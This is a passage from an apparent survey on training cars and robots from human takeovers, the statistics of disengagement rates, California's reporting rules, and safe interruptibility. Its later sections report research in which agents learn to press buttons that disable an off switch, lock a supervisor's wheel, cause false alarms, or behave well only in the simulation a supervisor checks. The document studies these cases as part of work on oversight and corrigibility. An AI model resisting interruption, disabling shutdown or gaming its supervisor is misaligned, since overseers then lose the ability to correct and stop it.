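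A robot can also learn a better response than its supervisor's. In the field tests of *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the expert usually stopped abruptly when an obstacle cut in from the side. Over nine cycles of deployment and retraining, the agent learned to steer behind the obstacle instead. Luo and colleagues wanted a car to draw this kind of lesson from emergency braking, but this result comes from a single scenario.

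### Takeovers in production cars

Cars already on the road can supply far more takeovers than any of these experiments. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 recorded takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. The most common problems were navigation (36%), lane changes (34%) and avoiding obstacles (22%).

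Ren and colleagues allow for drivers taking over at the wrong time or without good reason. For each moment in a recording, they create alternatives to the path the car took. Five of these shift the driver's correction earlier, by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. If the driver began to steer around a pedestrian three seconds into the plan, the earliest version has the car begin after half a second. Another 128 alternatives come from the car's own plans and random variations of them, in case the driver's correction was unnecessary or would not fit if it came earlier.

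A scoring network then ranks the candidates. It learns to favour those closest to the recorded path, with a tenth of the usual weight when a takeover is less than six seconds away. For those moments, it also minimises

log(1 + exp(score of the recorded path − average score of the alternatives)),

where the average gives more weight to high scores. If the recorded path scores 2 and the alternatives average 1, the loss is 1.31. Lowering the recorded path's score to 0 cuts the loss to 0.31. The network therefore learns to distrust paths that led to a takeover, without anyone having to say which alternative was right.

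The last step retrains the part of the driving model that plans the car's path. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate path replaces the recorded one as the example to copy only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This happened in about a third of cases. When Ren and colleagues removed these restrictions, replacements more than doubled and the car drove slightly worse.

In tests on computer reconstructions of 587 real scenes where drivers had taken over, the original model succeeded in 70.9%, a model that copied the recordings directly in 75.3%, and the full method in 81.6%, about 37 more scenes than direct copying. When the method could shift the driver's correction only by the shortest interval, half a second, success was 75.3%, so the gain seems to depend on having much earlier corrections to choose from.

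One weakness of the tests is that the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. Another is that the checks Ren and colleagues name cover collisions and invalid outputs, so they might miss a wrong turn, although navigation was the most common problem in the recordings. Ren and colleagues write that carmakers could send such updates to cars over the air, but they don't report doing so or driving the retrained model on a road.

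*DRARL* (2025) first tries to identify what caused each robotaxi takeover. If it finds no fault in the driving policy, it leaves the policy unchanged, much as Kendall and colleagues' safety driver cancelled irrelevant episodes. Otherwise, it retrains the policy in an imagined environment built around the cause. The retrained policy handled the original cases and similar ones.

Ren and colleagues' method learns from the driver's correction, while *DRARL* uses the takeover to decide what to practise. Ren and colleagues also describe World Engine, a system that finds difficult scenes in fleet recordings and generates new versions of them for training. It reportedly improved results in road tests, but its training doesn't rely directly on human corrections. A company that says its cars learn from driver takeovers could mean any of these approaches, and without a technical account, outsiders can't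 tell whether the cars learn from the corrections themselves.

### Why the road evidence is thin

Real-world training slows as the machine improves, because takeovers become rarer. LaND's training data contained a takeover about every 9 metres, and after the extra training the robot went 218 metres between takeovers. At that rate, collecting another 1,926 takeovers would mean walking behind the robot for 420 kilometres, or about 145 hours at the original pace. A simulator can shorten the wait by running many cars at once.

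Methods are also harder to compare on a real road. In the MetaDrive simulations of *From Learning to Mastery*, soft actor-critic had a safety cost of about 7,900 over a million steps, which makes it too dangerous to run on a campus. The paper compares its method with eight others in simulation but with none on the real vehicle.

Low speeds make supervision easier. At 10 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres while its driver takes a second to react, but at 100 km/h it travels 28. At the speed their reward favoured, Wang and colleagues' drone would move only 8 centimetres during its longest delay. Success at these speeds is therefore weak evidence that a person could safely supervise training on a motorway.

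None of the experiments on individual vehicles and robots compares supervisors either. In simulation, HACO's results varied widely when the person and the controls changed, and a real safety driver has more reason to be cautious than someone supervising a simulation. Ren and colleagues' recordings don't depend on a single supervisor, but their method doesn't model differences between drivers.

The car and sidewalk tests measured success by takeovers, which were also the training signal. A more tolerant supervisor would have increased the distance between takeovers even if the driving had been the same. PVP4Real's tests counted collisions and other failures directly, which is easier with a slow robot in a corridor than with a car in traffic.

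## Does a falling takeover rate mean a safer policy?

Researchers who train machines on takeovers usually plot the takeover rate and treat a falling curve as progress. Some use the rate to decide when to stop training, or to compare methods, as Kahn and colleagues did for LaND and behavioural cloning. The public also treats takeover rates as a measure of safety. In 2017, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued from test reports that cars weren't ready to drive without a person at the wheel, as BodyShop Business reported in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*.

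A training curve only has to show the direction of change for one machine, often with one supervisor on one route. That standard is much easier to meet than the one for a public safety figure, which has to mean the same thing for companies with different cars, roads and test drivers.

### Per mile, per trip and per hour

A takeover rate is the number of takeovers divided by some measure of how much the machine drove, such as miles, trips or hours. Robot studies often report the share of steps under human control instead, which also depends on how long each takeover lasts. Two formulas connect these measures:

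takeovers per hour = takeovers per mile × average speed,

share of time under human control = takeovers per hour × average length of a takeover in hours.

Suppose a company tests three versions of a car, and each needs 20 takeovers.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Trips | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Average speed (mph) | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Average length of a takeover (seconds) | 6 | 24 | 6 |
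| Takeovers per 100 miles | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Takeovers per trip | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Takeovers per hour | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Time under human control (%) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Version B has the lowest takeover rate per mile but the highest per trip. Version C has half of A's hourly rate only because it drives more slowly, and it needs help just as often on the same roads. Rates per mile are the easiest to compare with crash statistics, which are usually per mile too. The share of time under human control measures the supervisor's workload better than the car's safety.

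### How many takeovers it takes to see a difference

Suppose the old version of a car needs ten takeovers and the new version needs five over the same mileage. If the two were equally good, each of the 15 takeovers would be equally likely to come from either version, like a coin toss. The chance of 10 or more heads in 15 tosses is 4,944/32,768, or about 0.15. A gap at least this large in either direction therefore has a probability of about 0.30, so it would often appear even if the car hadn't improved.

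Halving the number of takeovers is stronger evidence that the takeover rate fell when the counts are larger. If the true rate had not changed and both policies drove the same distance, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction would be about 0.10 for 20 takeovers against 10, and 0.04 for 30 against 15. For LaND's drop from about 13 takeovers to 6 after retraining, it would be 0.17.

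As the car improves, it takes more miles to record enough takeovers to compare two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the takeover rate, a company needs enough miles for the old version to have about 45 takeovers, and the same mileage for the new one. In 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, according to BodyShop Business. At that rate, the test would need about 230,000 miles per version.

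Waymo's disengagement rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 miles between its 2015 and 2016 reports, far more than chance would explain. For 2017, The Drive's *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars’ Shortcomings* gives 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles, or 0.18 per 1,000. This further drop could be chance, since a difference at least that large would appear about 60% of the time if the true rate had not changed.

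These calculations treat takeovers as independent. If one set of roadworks causes six takeovers in a week, they carry less information than six unrelated ones, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated.

A test with no takeovers can't rule out a fairly high takeover rate. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of no takeovers in N miles is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so N miles without a takeover show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N. After 3,000 such miles, the car could still need help about once every 1,000 miles.

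Stopping training at the first run without a takeover makes the takeover rate even less reliable as evidence of safety. A car that needs help once per lap on average has a 37% chance of completing any given lap without help, so it has a 99% chance of at least one clean lap in ten. An engineer who stops at the first clean lap will therefore almost always see the car pass within ten laps, even if training has not improved it. The engineer should instead fix the number of test laps in advance and count the takeovers in all of them.

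Crashes are so much rarer than takeovers that measuring safety by crashes requires an enormous number of miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion.

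Rates of less serious events take fewer miles to establish. Using Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a car crashes no more often than humans do. But California requires only 50,000 supervised miles before a company can apply to test a car without a driver. Even if those miles were crash-free, the car's crash rate could still be up to 32 times the human one. The state also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe.

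Takeovers are an appealing safety measure because they produce usable numbers within thousands of miles rather than millions. Their value depends on whether the takeover rate rises and falls with the danger.

### Why the rate can fall on its own

Easier routes lower the takeover rate without any change to the car. For example, if a car needs 1 takeover per 1,000 miles on city streets and 0.1 on motorways, cutting the share of miles driven on city streets from 80% to 40% lowers the overall rate from 0.82 to 0.46. Of Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016, 112 happened on local streets. California's reports did not divide the miles by type of road, so outsiders could not calculate a rate for each type.

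The takeover rate also falls when a supervisor comes to trust the car. Suppose the car gets into ten dangerous situations per 1,000 miles, and the test driver steps in for eight of them. A year later, the car still gets into ten, but the driver steps in for only five. The takeover rate has fallen by more than a third, while the number of dangerous situations without a takeover has risen from two to five. However, Wang and colleagues found that people were stricter with a more competent robot arm. With supervisors like that, the takeover rate would understate the policy's improvement.

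Besides parking, a car can avoid takeovers by braking hard whenever it is unsure. Its own test driver may see nothing to correct, but the driver behind has to stop in time. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing, cites a finding that 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for inappropriate hard braking after several such collisions, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. People also hit cars that brake properly, so the 58% doesn't show how many of these crashes the cars' braking caused.

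Training a policy to reduce its takeover rate makes the rate a less reliable measure of safety, because the policy learns whatever lowers it, including ways to escape the supervisor's notice. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' drone often crashed without supervision when it had not been trained to copy the corrections. Companies that publish their takeover rates face a milder form of this problem, since they can lower the rate by choosing quieter roads or telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

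### Holding the route and the supervisor fixed

Defenders of the rate can reply that these problems come from careless comparison. If two versions of a car drive the same route under the same supervisor, with the same instructions, then easier roads or growing trust can't explain a difference in their takeover rates. The difference then reflects how often each version does something the supervisor objects to, which is a reasonable measure of competence. In the ring-moving task of *UniIntervene++*, for instance, the robot's share of control rose along with its unassisted success.

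The reply is right about training curves and comparisons between methods if researchers hold the supervisor fixed. A person who knows which version is driving may judge it differently, as WHIRL's operator could have done. Researchers could prevent this by hiding the version and randomising the order, or by replacing the person with a program that applies the same rule every time.

Even with a perfectly consistent supervisor, the takeover rate reflects only the faults that supervisor objects to. For example, one of Pronovost and colleagues' supervisors ignored fast descents, and some landers crashed. A policy trained with one supervisor may also have learned that supervisor's blind spots. A better final test uses a different supervisor or counts failures directly, as in PVP4Real's corridor trials.

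### Disengagements and crashes

If companies' reported road-test disengagements were a good guide to danger, companies with fewer disengagements per mile should also have fewer crashes per mile once they remove the test driver. Data from supervised tests can't show this directly, because the driver's takeovers prevent some of the crashes. In the example of the trusting supervisor, the cautious driver had more takeovers and fewer unhandled dangers in the same car. In supervised tests, companies with more disengagements could therefore have fewer crashes, even if each company's car became safer as its own disengagements fell.

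In *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) found a strong correlation between the number of accidents and the number of autonomous miles in early Californian data. Any fleet with a steady crash rate would show that pattern, so we can't tell from it whether a low disengagement rate predicts a low crash rate. The researchers also found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control. A car at 30 mph travels about 11 metres in that time.

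A disengagement can itself be dangerous. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Federal investigators found that the software could have mistaken a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location. A count of disengagements gives this event the same weight as a driver's routine correction of a slow lane change.

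### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) produced the best-known figures of this kind. Its former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a driverless car, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

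Every year, companies had to report the cause of each disengagement, the kind of road, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also reported each car's autonomous miles per month. Under the definition, companies had to judge whether safety had required a takeover or the driver had only been careful.

The last reports cover 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, when cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on public roads. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as cars under deployment permits, which companies need to offer a commercial service.

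Journalists and campaigners compared the companies anyway. The Drive reported that Waymo had the lowest rate for 2017. BodyShop Business's 2016 figures included one disengagement in 638 miles for BMW and 336 in 673 miles for Mercedes-Benz. Because BMW had only one disengagement, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.04 to 8.7 per 1,000 miles, so it could have been better than Waymo's or more than 40 times worse. Mercedes-Benz's rate was certainly higher in its own tests, but harder tests, more cautious drivers or a weaker car could each explain that.

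The mileage total is also a poor denominator for takeovers because it includes miles with no test driver on board. According to the Assembly's paper, 4.192 million of the 9 million miles were driverless. If a company had 100 disengagements in a million supervised miles and then added a million driverless miles with none reported, its overall rate would halve. That might reflect real progress, but it might also reflect the absence of a test driver who could take over.

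### What replaced them

On 28 April 2026, California approved new rules that ended disengagement reporting (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies had objected to the reports and asked for a narrower measure. But the old rule covered only failures and takeovers that were necessary for safe operation, so either companies were reporting more than they had to or the DMV described its own rule too broadly.

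The final text, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, replaces the disengagement with a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to one, with the time, location and cause, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened without the takeover.

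The table shows who must report what, based on the rules and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Level 3, 4 and 5 cars all drive themselves, but only Level 3 cars need a person ready to take over.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly | – | Quarterly, Level 3 |
| Immobilisations | – | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
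| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | – |
| Autonomous miles | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collisions | Within days, then monthly | Within days, then monthly | Within days, then monthly |

Collision reports were due as soon as the rules took effect. Monthly reporting of the other items began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so apparently neither system covers takeovers in the months between.

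An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. The company must name the object that triggered the braking or state that the system recognised none. These two reports cover some of the ways a car can avoid takeovers and still cause trouble.

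However, the new takeover count may miss the most informative cases. If a car with nothing broken misjudges a gap and the driver steps in, a company could argue that there was no malfunction. The form's list of causes includes other road users, weather and construction, which suggests a broader reading of "malfunction". How well the count measures driving skill will depend on how companies interpret the term.

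The rules still leave out ordinary driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to watch the road at all times. Owners' tallies of takeovers in these cars have the same weaknesses as the company figures, because each owner picks the route, decides when to step in and chooses whether to report the trip. The Level 3 reports will include some official takeover counts from privately owned cars, but only one company held a Level 3 permit in June 2026, and it doesn't have to report the time or place of takeovers in those cars.

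The DMV's strongest action since then was a response to specific incidents, not to a rate. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to corrective measures.

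Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California up to 19 November, but that count doesn't adjust for mileage or fault, and Waymo runs a large commercial fleet there. The company's claim and the DMV's concern could both be correct, because a car that mishandled one construction zone in ten, and met one every 1,000 miles, would still go 10,000 miles on average between failures.

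## Can an agent learn from takeovers and stay safely interruptible?

A car trained to reduce its takeover rate has a reason to drive well, but it would also have a reason to lock the supervisor's steering wheel if it could. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning methods that give an agent no reason to prevent or cause interruptions. They define an interruption as any period in which a person overrides the agent's policy, which includes both takeovers and shutdowns.

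In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for outdoor work falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

### The definition

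An *interruption scheme* has three parts. The function I(h), between 0 and 1, indicates whether the history h calls for an interruption. The number θₜ caps the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t. The policy π_INT chooses the actions during the interruption. If the agent's own policy is π, it acts according to the *interruptible policy*

θₜ × I(h) × π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θₜ × I(h)) × π(a|h).

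In the lane example, I is 1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere, and π_INT steers back. With θ = 0.9, a car at the edge follows π_INT 90% of the time and its own policy otherwise. So θ describes how reliably the car obeys, not how often the supervisor wants to interrupt.

The policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every I and every π_INT, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which

V*(h) − V_π(h) → 0

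as the interrupted agent gathers experience. V*(h) is the discounted reward that the best policy would collect after history h if nobody interrupted again, and V_π(h) is the same total for the agent's own policy. A weaker version only requires the gap to vanish on average over time. In both versions, a person can interrupt the agent many times, but the agent has to end up acting as if no interruption will ever come again.

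An interruption changes which action the agent takes but not the reward. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has written a correct reward for the task.

The agent can't learn the value of an action that a supervisor always blocks, so *Safely Interruptible Agents* adds two conditions on exploration. The agent's own policy has to settle on the highest-valued action in each state, and the interrupted agent still has to try every action in every state infinitely often. In one schedule that works, on its nth visit to a state, the agent acts at random with probability c/√n and obeys an interruption with probability θ = 1 − c′/√n. With both constants at 1, a car on its 100th visit to the edge has a 10% chance of exploring and a 10% chance of escaping the interruption. Its chance of doing both is 1%, or 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the car never stops exploring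 at the edge. If both probabilities shrank as 1/n, the sum of their products would be finite, and the car might try some actions only a few times.

For this guarantee to hold, the car must sometimes ignore the supervisor at the edge early in training, which no safety driver would accept.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

The update in the lane example, which moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′)), is called *Q-learning*. An interruption can change what the car does in the next state, s′, but the update always uses the highest value there. Interruptions therefore affect how often the car updates each value but not the number that the value moves toward. With a finite number of states, suitable learning rates and enough exploration, the values converge to the correct ones. Orseau and Armstrong use this to prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible.

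*Sarsa*, an on-policy algorithm, updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent takes next. So if an interruption chose that action, Sarsa learns how good the interrupted behaviour is.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with a two-state problem and a discount of 0.5. In one state, the agent can stay put and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 and move to the other state. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay, and its policy remains 0.2 short of the best one however long it trains.

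The repair, called Safe Sarsa, changes one term. The agent draws the next action for the update from its own policy, even if an interruption dictates the action it actually takes. Safe Sarsa then converges to the same values as Q-learning.

They also prove the weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic, computable environment. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist shutdown.

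### The conflict

Orseau and Armstrong's robot has nothing to learn from the person who carries it in from the rain. Supervisors of learning cars and robot arms, by contrast, often take over because the machine is doing something wrong. That leads to a conflict:

1. An agent is safely interruptible only if the policy it settles on doesn't depend on when or how people interrupt it.
2. An agent learns from takeovers only if the policy it settles on does depend on when or how people take over.
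3. So no agent can learn from takeovers and be safely interruptible with respect to those same takeovers.

Premise 1 follows from the definition, which covers every possible interruption function, including one where the supervisor takes over at random or maliciously. This makes the agent immune to bad supervisors but also prevents it from learning anything from good ones.

Premise 2 has an exception, because takeovers can speed up learning without changing the policy the robot eventually learns. HIL-SERL comes close to this. It gives takeovers no reward of their own, and its update uses the action the robot would take next, much as Safe Sarsa does. In theory, the operator's steps are only extra experience, and the robot would eventually reach the same policy without them. This theory describes real systems only loosely, because training is short and neural networks estimate the values. Liu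 and colleagues found that HIL-SERL overvalued the poor steps before takeovers.

The exception also requires an adequate task reward. If the reward left out a danger that only the supervisor's takeovers revealed, an agent that ignored the takeovers would never learn about it.

But premise 1 requires more than most people mean by indifference. An agent could change how it drives because of takeovers without valuing the takeover itself. It would treat a takeover at the edge as evidence that the edge is dangerous. Locking the wheel would not make the edge less dangerous, so the agent would have no reason to lock it.

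### Locked wheels and false alarms

A takeover penalty gives an agent a reason to prevent takeovers. Suppose gusts of wind push the lane car to the edge on one step in ten, however well it steers, and the supervisor steers it back each time. The car earns 1 for every step on which it moves. Without a penalty, its discounted total is 10 whether or not the supervisor can take over, so it gains nothing by locking the wheel. A penalty of 1 per takeover reduces its reward by 0.1 per step on average, which lowers the total to 9. Locking the wheel brings the total back to 10, even though the wind is just as strong and the supervisor can no longer correct the car. The penalty gives value to any action that makes a takeover less likely, whether or not it makes the driving safer.

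A bonus for corrected steps can have the opposite effect. Suppose that, on a calm road, the car earns an extra 0.2 for each step the supervisor steers, and that it can sound a false alarm that makes the supervisor steer for the next step. If it sounds the alarm every other step, it earns 1, 1.2, 1, 1.2 and so on, for a discounted total of 10.9 instead of 10. Q-OIL's second critic would prevent this by keeping the bonus out of the values of earlier steps. The false alarm would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as ordinary driving.

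### What each method breaks

The table shows how the main kinds of takeover learning depart from the conditions for safe interruptibility.

| Method | What a takeover changes | Condition it breaks | Possible incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (RLIF) | The reward | Interruptions leave the reward alone | Prevent takeovers |
| Proxy values (PVP) | The values, directly | Values come only from the task reward | Cause takeovers, if high values spread backward |
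| Weighted regression | Which actions the policy copies | The final policy doesn't depend on interruptions | None from planning ahead |
| Learned limit | The cost function | The objective stays fixed | Depends on what the cost attaches to |

Weighted regression doesn't learn value estimates that could carry the effect of a takeover back to earlier steps. Its policy can still pick up habits from the data that happen to cause or prevent takeovers, but not because they have that effect.

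A learned limit is safest if the cost depends on the car's position. If the learner uses features such as whether the supervisor's hands are on the wheel, it may assign the cost to supervision itself. Another problem arises while the cost is still changing, because methods such as Expert Intervention Learning treat steps without a takeover as good enough. If the wheel is locked, no takeovers happen at the edge, so the learner would gradually come to treat the edge as safe.

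### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of safe interruptibility. A robot earns 50 points for walking down a corridor to a goal and loses 1 point for every step, up to 100 steps. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the robot and holding it there until the episode ends. The robot can prevent this by taking a detour to step on a button.

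Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 4. The direct route earns 40 or −100 with equal probability, averaging −30, while the button route always earns 36. An agent that maximises reward presses the button, but a safely interruptible agent ignores it.

A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of DQN, ignored it, as the theory predicts, but only after Leike and colleagues changed which action it learned from. During an interruption, the robot proposes going left, toward the goal, but the environment makes it push against a wall. When Rainbow learns from the proposed action, it concludes that going left often gets it stuck, which makes the button worth pressing. If it learns from the executed action instead, it links getting stuck only to pushing against the wall.

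They also turned off Rainbow's *multi-step returns*, which add up several observed rewards before using an estimate, because these make the algorithm partly on-policy. An engineer could therefore lose the property by making a routine choice to speed up training.

### How other algorithms respond

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises these results. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the standard model, which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can represent takeovers, blocked actions, physical damage to the machine, and a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

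An agent can get around modifications in two ways. It can steer toward states where they are less likely, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Or it can change its policy so that the supervisor doesn't object in the current state. Langlois and Everitt show that an algorithm's objective determines which of these it learns:

- Q-learning ignores modifications altogether and learns the best policy for a world without them.
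- Sarsa does the same if it updates with an action drawn from its own policy (*Virtual Sarsa*, essentially Safe Sarsa).
- Sarsa that updates with the executed action (*Empirical Sarsa*) takes future modifications into account but ignores the current one, so it learns to avoid states where they happen. In some problems, its objective has no solution at all.
- Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, can learn to get around modifications in both ways.

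Being on-policy is therefore not the deciding factor, as Leike and colleagues had suggested, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications.

To test this, Langlois and Everitt gave agents a task they could do in simulation or in reality. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same behaviors earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The agent's choice between simulation and reality is reversed 10% of the time, which gives the average rewards in the table.

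| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes |

An honest agent would average 1.8, but the evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only in the simulation that the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that the reward has a flaw. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The off-switch results were less consistent, and some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies, probably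 because the learning rate was fixed.

An agent that ignores modifications to its actions may also fail to avoid damage. In another gridworld, a robot can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and agents trained with the other two algorithms avoided it. An engineer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the executed action for takeovers and the proposed action for damage, but has to know in advance which modifications are takeovers and which are damage.

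These results don't establish how *policy-gradient* methods behave. These methods adjust the policy directly and include PPO, which several takeover studies use. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple one, REINFORCE, on a problem where a supervisor favoured actions the policy was unlikely to take. They found that it behaved differently from all the other algorithms they tested, and left the explanation to future work.

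The theorem about Q-learning also doesn't guarantee safe interruptibility for an agent that receives a takeover penalty. Q-learning ignores a supervisor who only replaces actions, but the penalty makes the supervisor's decisions part of the reward it maximises. An off-policy algorithm such as RLIF's could therefore still learn to disable a switch.

### Two cars on a narrow road

A machine can also learn from interruptions of another machine. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars that earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's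 car therefore learns to tailgate, so Adam can't brake safely when there is snow on the road.

Several agents that keep adapting to each other may never settle on a best policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues define safe interruptibility one update at a time. The agents must keep exploring, and the distribution of the next value must not depend on θ, given the agents' current values, the state and the action. Q-learning meets this definition if every agent can see what all the others did.

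Safe interruptibility fails when several agents learn together and each sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents earn 1 when they both choose 0 or both choose 1. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The second agent already prefers 1 and chooses at random 10% of the time, so without interruptions it chooses 0 on 5% of steps. If interruptions take effect 90% of the time, this falls to 0.5%. The first agent's choice of 0 then earns the reward a tenth as often, and because it can't see the second agent's actions, it learns a lower value for choosing 0.

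El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that if every agent receives a signal whenever any of them is interrupted, the agents can discard those steps and learn as if there had been no interruptions. The proof requires that interruptions depend on the state and the action, not on the outcome. Suppose that going straight while drifting on an icy road takes the car to the edge 40% of the time, and a human takes over whenever it does. If an engineer deletes the steps that led to takeovers, going straight will always look safe in the remaining data. Sirius deletes such steps without this problem because it copies actions instead of estimating their consequences, but deleting them would mislead a value-based learner.

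These results apply to tables of values, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

### Separating shutdowns from corrections

One way to reconcile the two goals is to let the agent learn from corrections but keep shutdowns neutral. If the algorithm records a shutdown as the end of all future reward, the agent will avoid shutdowns, and if it records one as the end of future penalties, the agent may seek them. The neutral choice is to count the rewards and penalties that would have followed without the shutdown. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the general aim as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

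Pronovost and colleagues recorded emergency stops in this neutral way so that their lander would not prioritize avoiding them over everything else. In Kendall and colleagues' study, the safety driver could also cancel an episode after an irrelevant takeover. Neither study gave the machine a way to interfere with the supervisor.

The separation also depends on people labelling their own actions. A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a crash may be correcting the car, ending the trip, or both.

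It is also unclear whether an agent should always be neutral about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from a version of the problem in which an agent must shut down on request and must not prevent or cause such requests. The paper drops the ban on causing them, since people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe, and limits the problem to particular circumstances, because the right response to shutdown can vary.

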